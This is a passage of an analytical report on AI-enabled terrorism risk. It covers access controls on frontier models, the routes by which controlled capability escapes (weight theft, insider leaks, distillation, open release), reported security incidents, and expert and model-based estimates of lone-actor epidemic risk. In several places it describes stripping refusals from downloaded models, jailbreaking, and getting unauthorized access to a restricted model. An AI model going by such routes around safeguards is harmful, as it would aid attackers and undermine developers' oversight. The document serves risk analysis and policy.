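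This is a convincing account of most terrorists, and the long record of failed chemical and biological plots supports it. It is weaker on how quickly groups adopt AI. Free chatbots are widespread and easy to use, so they are the kind of tool sceptics expect terrorists to adopt, and Boko Haram adopted them within a few years. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves say that nihilists and cults are a bigger danger than political groups because they have no supporters to lose. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about the Islamic State, similarly conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the likelier ones only moderately worse. They add that small efficiency gains can accumulate into large effects.

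### What access control can take away

Access control can remove only the help that restricted models give beyond what a small actor can get elsewhere. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier, so they should by now have overtaken the models in the Active Site trial, at least in general ability. The trial's models also ran without safety filters, as a downloaded model can. The trial's result is therefore a reasonable first guess at how much free models now help a novice, whatever the restrictions on frontier models. They perhaps multiply the chance of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.4, and probably by less than 2.6.

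Even a gain of that size could matter. In the earlier illustration, where one person in 100,000 is able to cause mass casualties, the chance that anyone is both willing and able was 8%. If AI made 1.4 times as many people able, the chance would rise to 11%, and at 2.6 times it would be 19%. Using a laboratory result to estimate how many more people would be able is crude, because most of the participants who did better at single tasks still failed to finish the core sequence.

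Controlling access to advanced AI does very little to reduce an attacker's ability to use guns, vehicles or homemade bombs. The information is on the web, and open models with their safeguards removed will repeat it. Refusals by the main commercial services still delay an attacker to some extent, and a suspicious request can alert the company.

Strict control helps most against trained people, who gained a good deal from a frontier model in Anthropic's planning exercise and could use it better than a novice could. The best public example of a control reducing uplift is the researcher whom Anthropic's filter kept on weak models, although the company itself estimated how little the researcher gained. Checks on users would extend that protection to the many requests that a filter has to let through. They would keep out most novices, and probably a cult whose scientists had left their jobs to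 join it, but they would do much less to stop someone with a respectable post and a plausible project. Ivins had both, and the Army had vetted him and cleared him to work with anthrax.

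## How controlled capability gets out

Filters and checks on users work only while the developer controls the model, and a capability can spread beyond that control in four ways. A thief can steal the weights. Someone with authorised access can leak them or let other people use that access. Another company can copy much of the model's behaviour by training its own model on the original's answers. A competitor can build an equally capable model and let anyone download it.

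| Route | Who could plausibly do it | How it would reach a small actor |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | State hacking agencies, and perhaps the best criminal groups where security is poor | The thief shares, sells or loses the copy |
| Leak by someone with access | Employees, contractors, customers and partner companies | The leaker posts the model online or passes it to the group |
| Copying from answers | AI companies that can afford to train a large model, or small teams for much weaker imitations | The copier publishes its own model |
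| Open release by a competitor | Well-funded AI developers | Anyone can download it |

A lone actor whose job gives them access to a model could leak it without help. The other routes mostly require an organisation. Open release needs the most money, but it is the only route that happens routinely.

### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for judging protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. They asked how feasible 38 kinds of attack that could help someone obtain a model's weights would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) on the scale is the protection needed against one class.

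| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack indiscriminately |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
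| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that matter most to such a state |

SL3 is the important threshold for small actors. Terrorist groups, criminals and lone employees all belong to the first three classes of attacker, so a company that really meets SL3 should usually stop any of them from stealing its weights directly. A company at SL2 has no particular protection against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

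The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state agency that had made the theft a priority. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

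### How secure the developers are now

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3 and describes their defences as adequate against cybercriminals and insiders but not against states.

The developers' own claims are similar but vaguer. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons, but maintained that their security would keep extremists from stealing the weights. Anthropic's security standard for such models, ASL-3, was not meant to stop states or what the company called sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to about SL4 for others. These levels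 are targets, and publishing them does not show that the company has reached them.

Outsiders have little means of checking how well developers protect their model weights. Anthropic gives the subject about two pages in a risk report of more than a hundred. A detailed account would help thieves, so some reticence is sensible, but independent auditors could examine the details privately. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the frameworks of the five large American developers sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, although Anthropic has committed to third-party ones.

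Anthropic also decided that its next models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). (Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.) The company therefore delayed training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a short time to move up a whole level on RAND's scale, since some of the measures for the highest levels could take years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that the law should require testing and auditing of frontier developers.

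### Leaks and break-ins on the public record

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta meant to give the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, but about a week later someone posted a copy that anybody could download. RAND treats this as a known case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It counts as arguable a second case, from January 2024, in which an employee of a customer with early access leaked a model belonging to the French developer Mistral.

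In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, and no frontier developer would hand out a restricted model so freely now. The LLaMA leak also mattered less than it might have, because it came only about four and a half months before Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023. Neither model was close to being useful to someone planning mass casualties, so the absence of any known disaster is weak evidence of what a leak would do today.

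Recent cases involve companies with much better security. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, traced it to him and called the FBI. The complaint does not explain how he might have wanted to use the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng.

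If the accusation is true, the case supports RAND's experts, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. It also shows that OpenAI noticed quickly, since the company said the device had been in place for only a few days. Protecting the weights does not stop people from revealing other secrets in conversation. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere.

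On 26 October, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws in Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access to some systems but said that the agents never reached model weights, source code or customer conversations. It also said that its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

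Neither side's account is settled, but both are compatible with the company protecting its model weights much better than its payroll, as it should. The speed is still worrying, because a few people with AI agents did in half a day what might once have taken a skilled team much longer. RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that only large organisations have large capabilities, and AI agents could make that assumption less reliable.

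In the case most relevant to small actors, a group got access to a controlled model without stealing it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got access on the day Anthropic announced the plan and had used the model regularly since. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one forum member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

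The people who gained access had neither a state's resources nor a copy of the weights. They got in because Anthropic had shared a restricted model with partners, each with its own employees. Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from journalists, or at least was still investigating when the story appeared, so a group with worse intentions might also have had some time to use the model.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. None of these incidents since the LLaMA and Mistral leaks is known to have given an unauthorized person a frontier model's weights. But a theft could have gone unnoticed or unreported. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and that many national security specialists said the public never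 hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. The lack of known thefts is better evidence against theft by a criminal who wants to sell the model or a leaker who wants to publish it, because the copy would probably turn up.

### Copying a model from its answers

A company can train a model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. It does not need the better model's weights, only permission, real or faked, to ask that model a great many questions. RAND lists distillation as one of 38 kinds of attack. Its experts mostly agreed that nobody knew how well such methods would work, and RAND recommended more research.

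Small teams can cheaply imitate a stronger model by training a weaker one on its outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model, spending less than $600 on data and computing. In a small blind comparison, their model, Alpaca, did about as well as OpenAI's. Two months later, researchers at Berkeley tested such imitations more thoroughly and found that they picked up the original's style but closed little of the gap in accuracy on harder tasks (Gudibande and colleagues, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). A cheap copy is therefore limited mostly by the abilities of the weaker model used to make it.

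Large developers can do far more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These companies release some of the strongest open-weight models, so what they learn this way can soon reach anyone. It is hard to say how much Claude's answers contributed to their models, since all three also have capable researchers and their own data.

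Distillation probably passes on general ability better than dangerous specifics, because the copier gets only refusals on subjects the service won't discuss. But a model that reasons better can make better use of published science, so the refusals give only partial protection.

### Open release and the diffusion lag

Small actors need none of these routes if a competitor publishes a similar model. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in hacking, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro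 came out shortly after that estimate, and Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the model's training data.

Other measures of the general lag range from about two months to ten, and much of the disagreement comes from the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online tracker, counts how many months before each leading open model's release a closed model had reached the same score. This lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and later fell to between two and three and a half months. But the tracker measures the lag only on release days, and the lag keeps growing until the next good open model appears. If each open model is two and a half months behind on release and a new one comes out every three months, the average lag is four months (2.5 + 3/2). Epoch AI found the same average for 2026, a gap in ability about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

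The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The most likely explanation is that some developers train on public questions or very similar material, which raises scores more than ability. The three-month figure may therefore be somewhat too low.

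DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, shows how much estimates can differ. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four tests and found that the model had essentially caught up with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The tracker instead matched it with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months old.

The lag may be longer for the capabilities that governments worry about most. Raschka compared open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and developers now reserve some of their strongest abilities for approved partners. None of these figures measures how well a model can coach someone through laboratory work, which would matter most for biological weapons. The lag there could be shorter or longer than three months.

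The United States could not lengthen the lag alone, because by Amodei's account American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. The developers that set the pace for open release are also largely outside the system of voluntary safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, none based in mainland China.

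### Falling costs

Cheaper computing also brings a fixed level of capability within reach of people with less money. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the most capable model available. RAND cites an estimate that training it cost $78 million, more than Aum Shinrikyo, a very rich cult, spent on all its weapons of mass destruction. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek V3 had cost about $5.6 million in computing. In SemiAnalysis' tests, V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. The cost of creating this level of capability had therefore fallen by a factor of about 14 in 21 months. By then OpenAI was selling a more advanced model, o1, which worked through problems at length before answering.

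A 14-fold fall in training cost over 21 months is about 4.5-fold a year. If the cost starts at C and falls by a factor f each year, it reaches a budget B after ln(C/B)/ln(f) years. At that pace, training a model like GPT-4 would have cost $1 million by early 2026, and would cost $10,000, the bottom of a novice's budget, by early 2029. These dates are very rough because they come from only two models. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. A small actor would struggle to hire engineers like DeepSeek's on its budget.

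Nobody needs to spend even that much, because DeepSeek published V3's weights. That leaves the cost of running a model, which has also fallen. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run open models as capable as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The real lag was probably longer, because tuning for the tests may have raised the scores of these smaller models more than those of the leading ones.

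An open model some months behind the frontier can still give attackers substantial help. According to a report of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, so a novice on the smallest budget could afford several.

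The training figures matter most under stricter rules than today's. If governments stopped the open release of capable models, the lag would depend on how soon a small group, or an unregulated company willing to sell to one, could afford to train such a model. By the rough estimate above, that could take years instead of the current few months, which would be a large improvement.

### Whether one stolen copy defeats the regime

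Some people doubt that access control can work at all, because they think a single theft would undo it. They assume that a stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled, runs without the developer's safeguards, and will reach small actors.

A developer can't recall a copy of its model that someone has posted online, as Meta found. A copy that the thief keeps private may be recoverable, since police sometimes seize criminals' computers. Most safeguards don't work on a stolen copy, because a thief, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can remove the refusals and escapes the developer's monitoring. Removing hazardous material from the training data still helps, because the thief can't recover from the weights what the model never learned. RAND concludes that, besides the weights, a thief needs little more than the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its design, which is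 harder to keep secret than the weights.

The weakest premise is that the copy will reach small actors. If the main developers are at SL3, most of the thieves who can steal from them are states. A state that has stolen a frontier model has good reasons to keep it to itself. Sharing it would give away an advantage, reveal the theft and invite retaliation if a terrorist used it. Few governments want to arm groups they can't control, especially with a model that could help start an epidemic.

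However, states sometimes lose control of tools they meant to keep secret. In 2017, hackers published a set of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools. Within months, other attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, which infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. The leak shows that software weapons can get out of even one of the world's best-defended agencies. It is weaker evidence that small actors benefit most from such leaks. The United States and its allies attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia's military, so the most damaging known uses of the leaked tools were by states.

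A state could also pass on a model indirectly, by letting a domestic company publish something built with the model's help. That seems more likely than giving the model to terrorists, and outsiders might not be able to tell the result from ordinary progress. Criminals, unlike states, have an incentive to spread a model because they steal things to sell them, and a disgruntled employee may want to publish it to embarrass the company. Small actors are therefore more likely to get a model from thieves at or below the SL3 class, which developers claim they can stop, than from a state.

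The more developers hold frontier models, the more likely a theft becomes, even if each developer is well defended. If five developers each had a 5% chance a year of losing a frontier model, the chance that at least one did would be 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If one theft in ten led to a copy in the hands of small actors, the yearly chance of that would be a little over 2%. The 5% and one-in-ten figures are illustrative, but the calculation shows why the security of the weakest frontier developer matters more than that of the best.

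The hardware needed to run a large model is expensive to buy but can be affordable to rent. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 15 data-centre chips. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them would cost $45 an hour, and $10,000 would pay for about 220 hours. Cost alone therefore wouldn't stop a patient lone actor with savings. But setting up such a model takes skill, and rental companies keep customer records, which expose the user to detection.

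Stolen models become outdated, but this matters less to a terrorist than to a company that needs the latest model to compete. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task only needs a model good enough for that task, and a copy that was good enough in 2026 will still be good enough in 2030, though the protections around potential victims may have improved by then.

Open release limits the damage from theft more than any of the factors these objections raise. Open models now trail the frontier by about four months, so a model that leaked a month after its launch would give small actors its capabilities about three months before they could download an equivalent. Those months could matter if the capability were very dangerous, but the regime would still protect the next model. If governments restricted open release and the lag grew to three years, the same leak would remove almost three years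 of protection. The one-copy argument is therefore weakest under today's loose regime and becomes stronger as the regime becomes stricter. Any government that limits open-weight models would also need to demand much better security from developers.

### Predictions about the first attack

We can still only forecast which of these routes the first serious attack would use. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, considers how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen with AI's help. Stephen Casper and Max Kamachee wrote it with colleagues including Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former members of Boko Haram. They look for the causes in specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments at each stage of a model's life, and sketch two hypothetical attacks. They then make nine falsifiable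 predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

It makes sense to include distributors, because a model that anyone can download has to be hosted somewhere, and the host can take down a dangerous one. On the evidence above, mistaken open releases seem more likely to help a small actor than the theft of a frontier model, because downloading a model requires no accomplice or break-in. The main exception is an attacker who already works for a developer or one of its partners.

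Casper and colleagues' predictions are falsifiable, which is an improvement on the Lugar survey's forecast of an undefined attack. But they concern how the first attack would happen, so they can be scored only if there is one. Even then, a single attack would be a small sample, and describing it accurately would not show that Casper and colleagues had judged the overall danger correctly.

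## Estimating the risk that remains

As far as anyone knows, no lone actor has ever started an epidemic, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Thirty years without such an attack rule out only rates above about one per decade. Righetti split an attack into stages, estimated the probability of each and multiplied them. His model treats trained biologists separately from everyone else, so it also gives a rough idea of how much of the danger access control could remove.

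### A model of a lone-actor epidemic

Righetti sorts people by education into three groups. The first consists of laboratory biologists with doctorates, the second of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the third of everyone else who could afford the equipment. For each group he estimates six quantities:

- A, the number of people
- L, the share who could succeed technically, given a working laboratory and no interference
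- O, the share of those who would also succeed operationally, in the real world
- R, the rate at which such people try in a given year, where trying means at least a month of effort
- E, the chance that a successful attack causes an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years
- D, the number of deaths if it does

The yearly chance of an epidemic from one group is A × L × O × R × E. Adding the chances for the three groups gives the total, and multiplying that by D gives deaths per year.

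Righetti considers the evidence good for A, where it comes mostly from statistics on university degrees, and for D, where it comes from natural epidemics. The evidence for L, R and E is poor. Some of the experts he interviewed about L thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online help.

### The calculation

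The table gives the rounded values from Righetti's summary. Where two values appear, the second is for a future with strong AI assistance.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| O | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
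| E | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12%, then 0.24% | 0.04%, then 0.87% | 0.01%, then 0.26% |

For the biologists without AI, the calculation is 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 × 0.2, or about 0.0012 (0.12%) a year. Righetti's summary describes O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but he uses it as a success rate in the body of his report and in his arithmetic, and the table above uses it the same way.

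In the AI scenario, systems have enabled another 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding virology task and can help people write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Developers have added no further safeguards. Righetti assumes that such systems would also double the biologists' technical success rate, and that twice as many people in the other two groups would try, since people are more willing to attempt something that looks achievable. He leaves O unchanged because he assumes that AI's help with operations and the lower average ability of the people who got that far would cancel out.

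The rounded values add up to about 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, which are the medians from a simulation that drew each parameter at random from a range of plausible values 100,000 times. The median of many products usually differs from the product of the best guesses.

Policymakers who rely on medians will also underestimate the danger. Suppose the true yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.02%, 0.15% or 1.4%. The median is 0.15%, but the probability of an epidemic next year is the average of the three, 0.52%. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline is 0.02% to 1.4%. If his simulated results are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average is about 0.35%.

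Righetti's death tolls, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, are also medians, though he calls them expected deaths. On the lognormal assumption, the averages would be nearer 8,000 and 60,000. These averages depend heavily on a small chance of an enormous epidemic. In the studies of natural epidemics he used, leaving out events that killed more than 100 million people lowered the average death toll per epidemic from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million.

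He also considers a worse future in which AI or other tools help people find more dangerous viruses. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but the median death toll rises to 52,000 because the epidemics are more severe.

### What access control would leave

In the rounded calculation, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk without AI and under 20% with it. They are fewer than 0.1% of the people in the model, but they are much more likely to succeed, and Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates. Strong AI assistance doubles their contribution to the risk and increases the contribution of the other two groups more than twentyfold.

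Access control therefore mainly removes the risk from novices. If it worked perfectly, it would cut the yearly risk in the AI scenario by nearly 90%, from 1.4% to 0.17%. Most of the remaining risk would come from people who didn't need the AI.

In practice, checks on users would let most working biologists through. The next table applies Righetti's rounded values to several degrees of control. The last two rows are illustrations, not his estimates.

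| Situation | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Biologists' share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance, or perfect control | 0.17% | 70% |
| Strong AI assistance without controls | 1.38% | 18% |
| Biologists keep access, and nobody else has it | 0.29% | 82% |
| Biologists keep access, and one novice in ten gets it anyway | 0.40% | 60% |

Even leaky control removes most of the added risk in this model. But the risk in the last row is still more than twice the baseline, and a bit over half of that increase comes from approved users.

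These figures assume that control lasts. If an equally capable open-weight model follows four months later, control lowers the annual risk from 1.38% to 0.17% for only those four months, which avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk in total for each such advance. That is still worthwhile, since it equals more than two years of baseline risk, but it is much less than avoiding 1.2 points every year.

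The AI scenario also goes some way beyond what anyone has measured. The Active Site trial's multiplier for novices is 1.4, or 2.6 at the top of the range. Applying these to L for everyone except the biologists raises the yearly risk from 0.17% to 0.19% and 0.26%, respectively. Newer models would probably raise both of these risks, and neither includes any help that biologists get.

The finding about biologists depends on a weak assumption, that they are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. If they were no more likely to try, their share of the baseline risk would fall from 70% to 19%, and the baseline would fall to 0.06%. Access control would then remove an even larger proportion of the risk in the AI scenario. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two thought the opposite. It seems reasonable to assume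 that biologists would think of such an attack more readily and expect to manage it, but that does not show that the right multiple is ten rather than three or thirty.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates

Others have asked experts to estimate the overall risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a July 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

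| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The fall to 0.4% starts from 1.25%, not the better-known 1.5%. By the median expert's estimates, safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

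The safeguards the experts assumed go well beyond anything in place in December 2026. Frontier models had to be proprietary, with closed weights, and developers had protections against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies also legally required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% therefore cannot be credited to access control alone, and it does not apply to a world in which anyone can download a model a few months behind the best.

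The survey's subject is also broader than Righetti's. The July survey used the term "human-caused", which Parry and colleagues, in a later survey for the same institute, define as covering accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. The term also covers states and organised groups, whereas Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by up to five people. His death threshold is lower, but this makes little difference because about 95% of the epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people. Taken at face value, 0.3% for all human causes and 0.15% for lone actors would mean that about half of the risk comes from accidents, organised groups and states. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but the comparison suggests that neither the 0.3% nor the 0.4% with safeguards should be treated as the risk from terrorists.

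Parry and colleagues asked a partly different set of forecasters how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the results of the Active Site trial. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A modest fall makes sense if most of the present risk does not come from novices, since a disappointing result for novices is then little evidence about the rest. The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question fit this view. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, a little over twice the original 0.3%. Multiplying the technical success of everyone but the biologists by five in Righetti's model raises the total by a factor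 of 2.2. The two increases are strikingly similar, but that may be only because both rest on the same beliefs about who is dangerous.

### Objections to the numbers

The estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk is equivalent to between one epidemic in 5,000 years and one in about 70 years. The range for deaths per year is 146 to 35,000. Among the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A government that used only the median would leave out most of what it had learned from these estimates.

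Estimates of how much AI multiplies the risk are more reliable than estimates of the risk itself. If E is half of what Righetti assumes, the risk halves with and without AI, and AI still multiplies it by about the same amount. The same is true if every group is ten times less likely to try. So although the upper end of his baseline range (1.4%) exceeds his median for the AI scenario (1.05%), this overlap is no reason to doubt that AI of that kind would increase the risk. A mistake about one group relative to another, as with the biologists' rate of trying, can change how much AI multiplies the risk.

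R is the weakest parameter. Righetti derived about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year from past plots, and about 0.1 per million people from a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents. The survey answers for biologists ranged from 1 to 100 per million, but he gave them less weight because some respondents seemed to have misread the question. Public records cannot show which estimate is right, because police do not publicise every case. The United States has about one known incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts told him that the true number was above ten a year.

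If his rates apply to everyone in each group, including the many who lack the skill to succeed, they imply, though he does not say so, that about 2.6 people a year worldwide make a serious start on an epidemic weapon, or nearly 80 over three decades. START's database records 82 attempts by individuals since 1990 to obtain CBRN weapons of any kind. Either most of these people are missing from the public record or the rates are too high, at least for the 200 million people with no science degree, who account for three-quarters of the 80. An error in that group's rate would hardly affect the baseline, since the group contributes less than a tenth of it, but would matter more in the AI scenario, where the group contributes almost a fifth.

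The model also covers only one threat, leaving out anthrax, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and any group of more than five, so Righetti suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone actors gain mainly information, while organised groups can turn that information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment. If that is right, a cult like Aum Shinrikyo might gain more from AI than anyone in Righetti's model. Adding separate estimates for the omitted threats would give a better total, but nobody has published a comparable set.

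Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make the estimate too high or too low. People tend to hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they may forget that attackers who pass one hard stage are probably good at the next, so the estimate for a long chain can be too low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which similarly multiplies the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and their harm, adds that a single number for a stage understates the risk when attackers have several routes through it. If two independent routes each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 36%.

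Errors that people share are harder to deal with. Suppose each of Righetti's six parameters is wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If they are all in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 64.

Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters review his estimates. Their medians, 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, were close to his. But they had read his draft first, and the five superforecasters had taken part in the July 2025 survey, which he used as evidence for several parameters. Their agreement is reassuring about his arithmetic and the plausibility of his reasoning, but it isn't independent confirmation. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the forecasters' answers varied much less in the second round than in the first, but by then they had seen one another's answers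 as well as the trial results, and some may simply have moved towards the group.

The forecasters' record is mixed where it can be checked. In the July 2025 survey, most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The forecasters in the later survey overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, assuming too readily that its answers would produce results.

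*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists checking such estimates against reality as an unsolved problem. It also leaves open whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much a given AI capability helps an attacker. Some participants were interested in using language models as simulated experts, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tried alongside a panel of human experts. Simulated experts cost little and can answer thousands of questions, but they are trained on the same literature that human experts read and have no better evidence about who wants to start an epidemic.

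### Decisions the numbers can support

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological weapons and found much of it speculative or weak in method. Righetti's model is a clear improvement because people who disagree have to say which link they disagree about. A sceptic who thinks practical skill is the barrier should argue for a low L, and one who thinks nobody wants to start an epidemic should argue for a low R. Laboratory trials can help settle the first dispute but not the second, where Righetti thinks governments with secret intelligence may be better placed to reduce the uncertainty.

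In the model, the two disputes matter most in combination. If only the science graduates' rate of technical success rises, from 1% to 10%, the median death toll stays below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of trying rises, to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. A company that tests only whether its AI makes people more capable could miss much of the danger, because a well-publicised success might also persuade more people to try.

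Rough numbers are good enough for some decisions about spending. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his AI scenario at about $100 billion, using the US government's figure for the value of preventing a death. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented all of them would still break even if his estimate were a hundred times too high. The case for cheap measures, such as filters on dangerous requests, therefore doesn't depend on knowing the risk precisely, but the case for expensive ones does. A ban on releasing capable open-weight models might cost science and business many billions of dollars a year. Depending on where the true risk falls within the range of these estimates, the ban could be well worth the cost or a serious mistake.

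Companies could also use the figures to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Righetti concludes that his AI scenario would meet that definition. His reviewers' median estimate, a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, would meet it too. A company could therefore agree in advance to add safeguards when a trial shows that its model has passed the threshold, without first settling whether the right number is 6,000 or 12,000.

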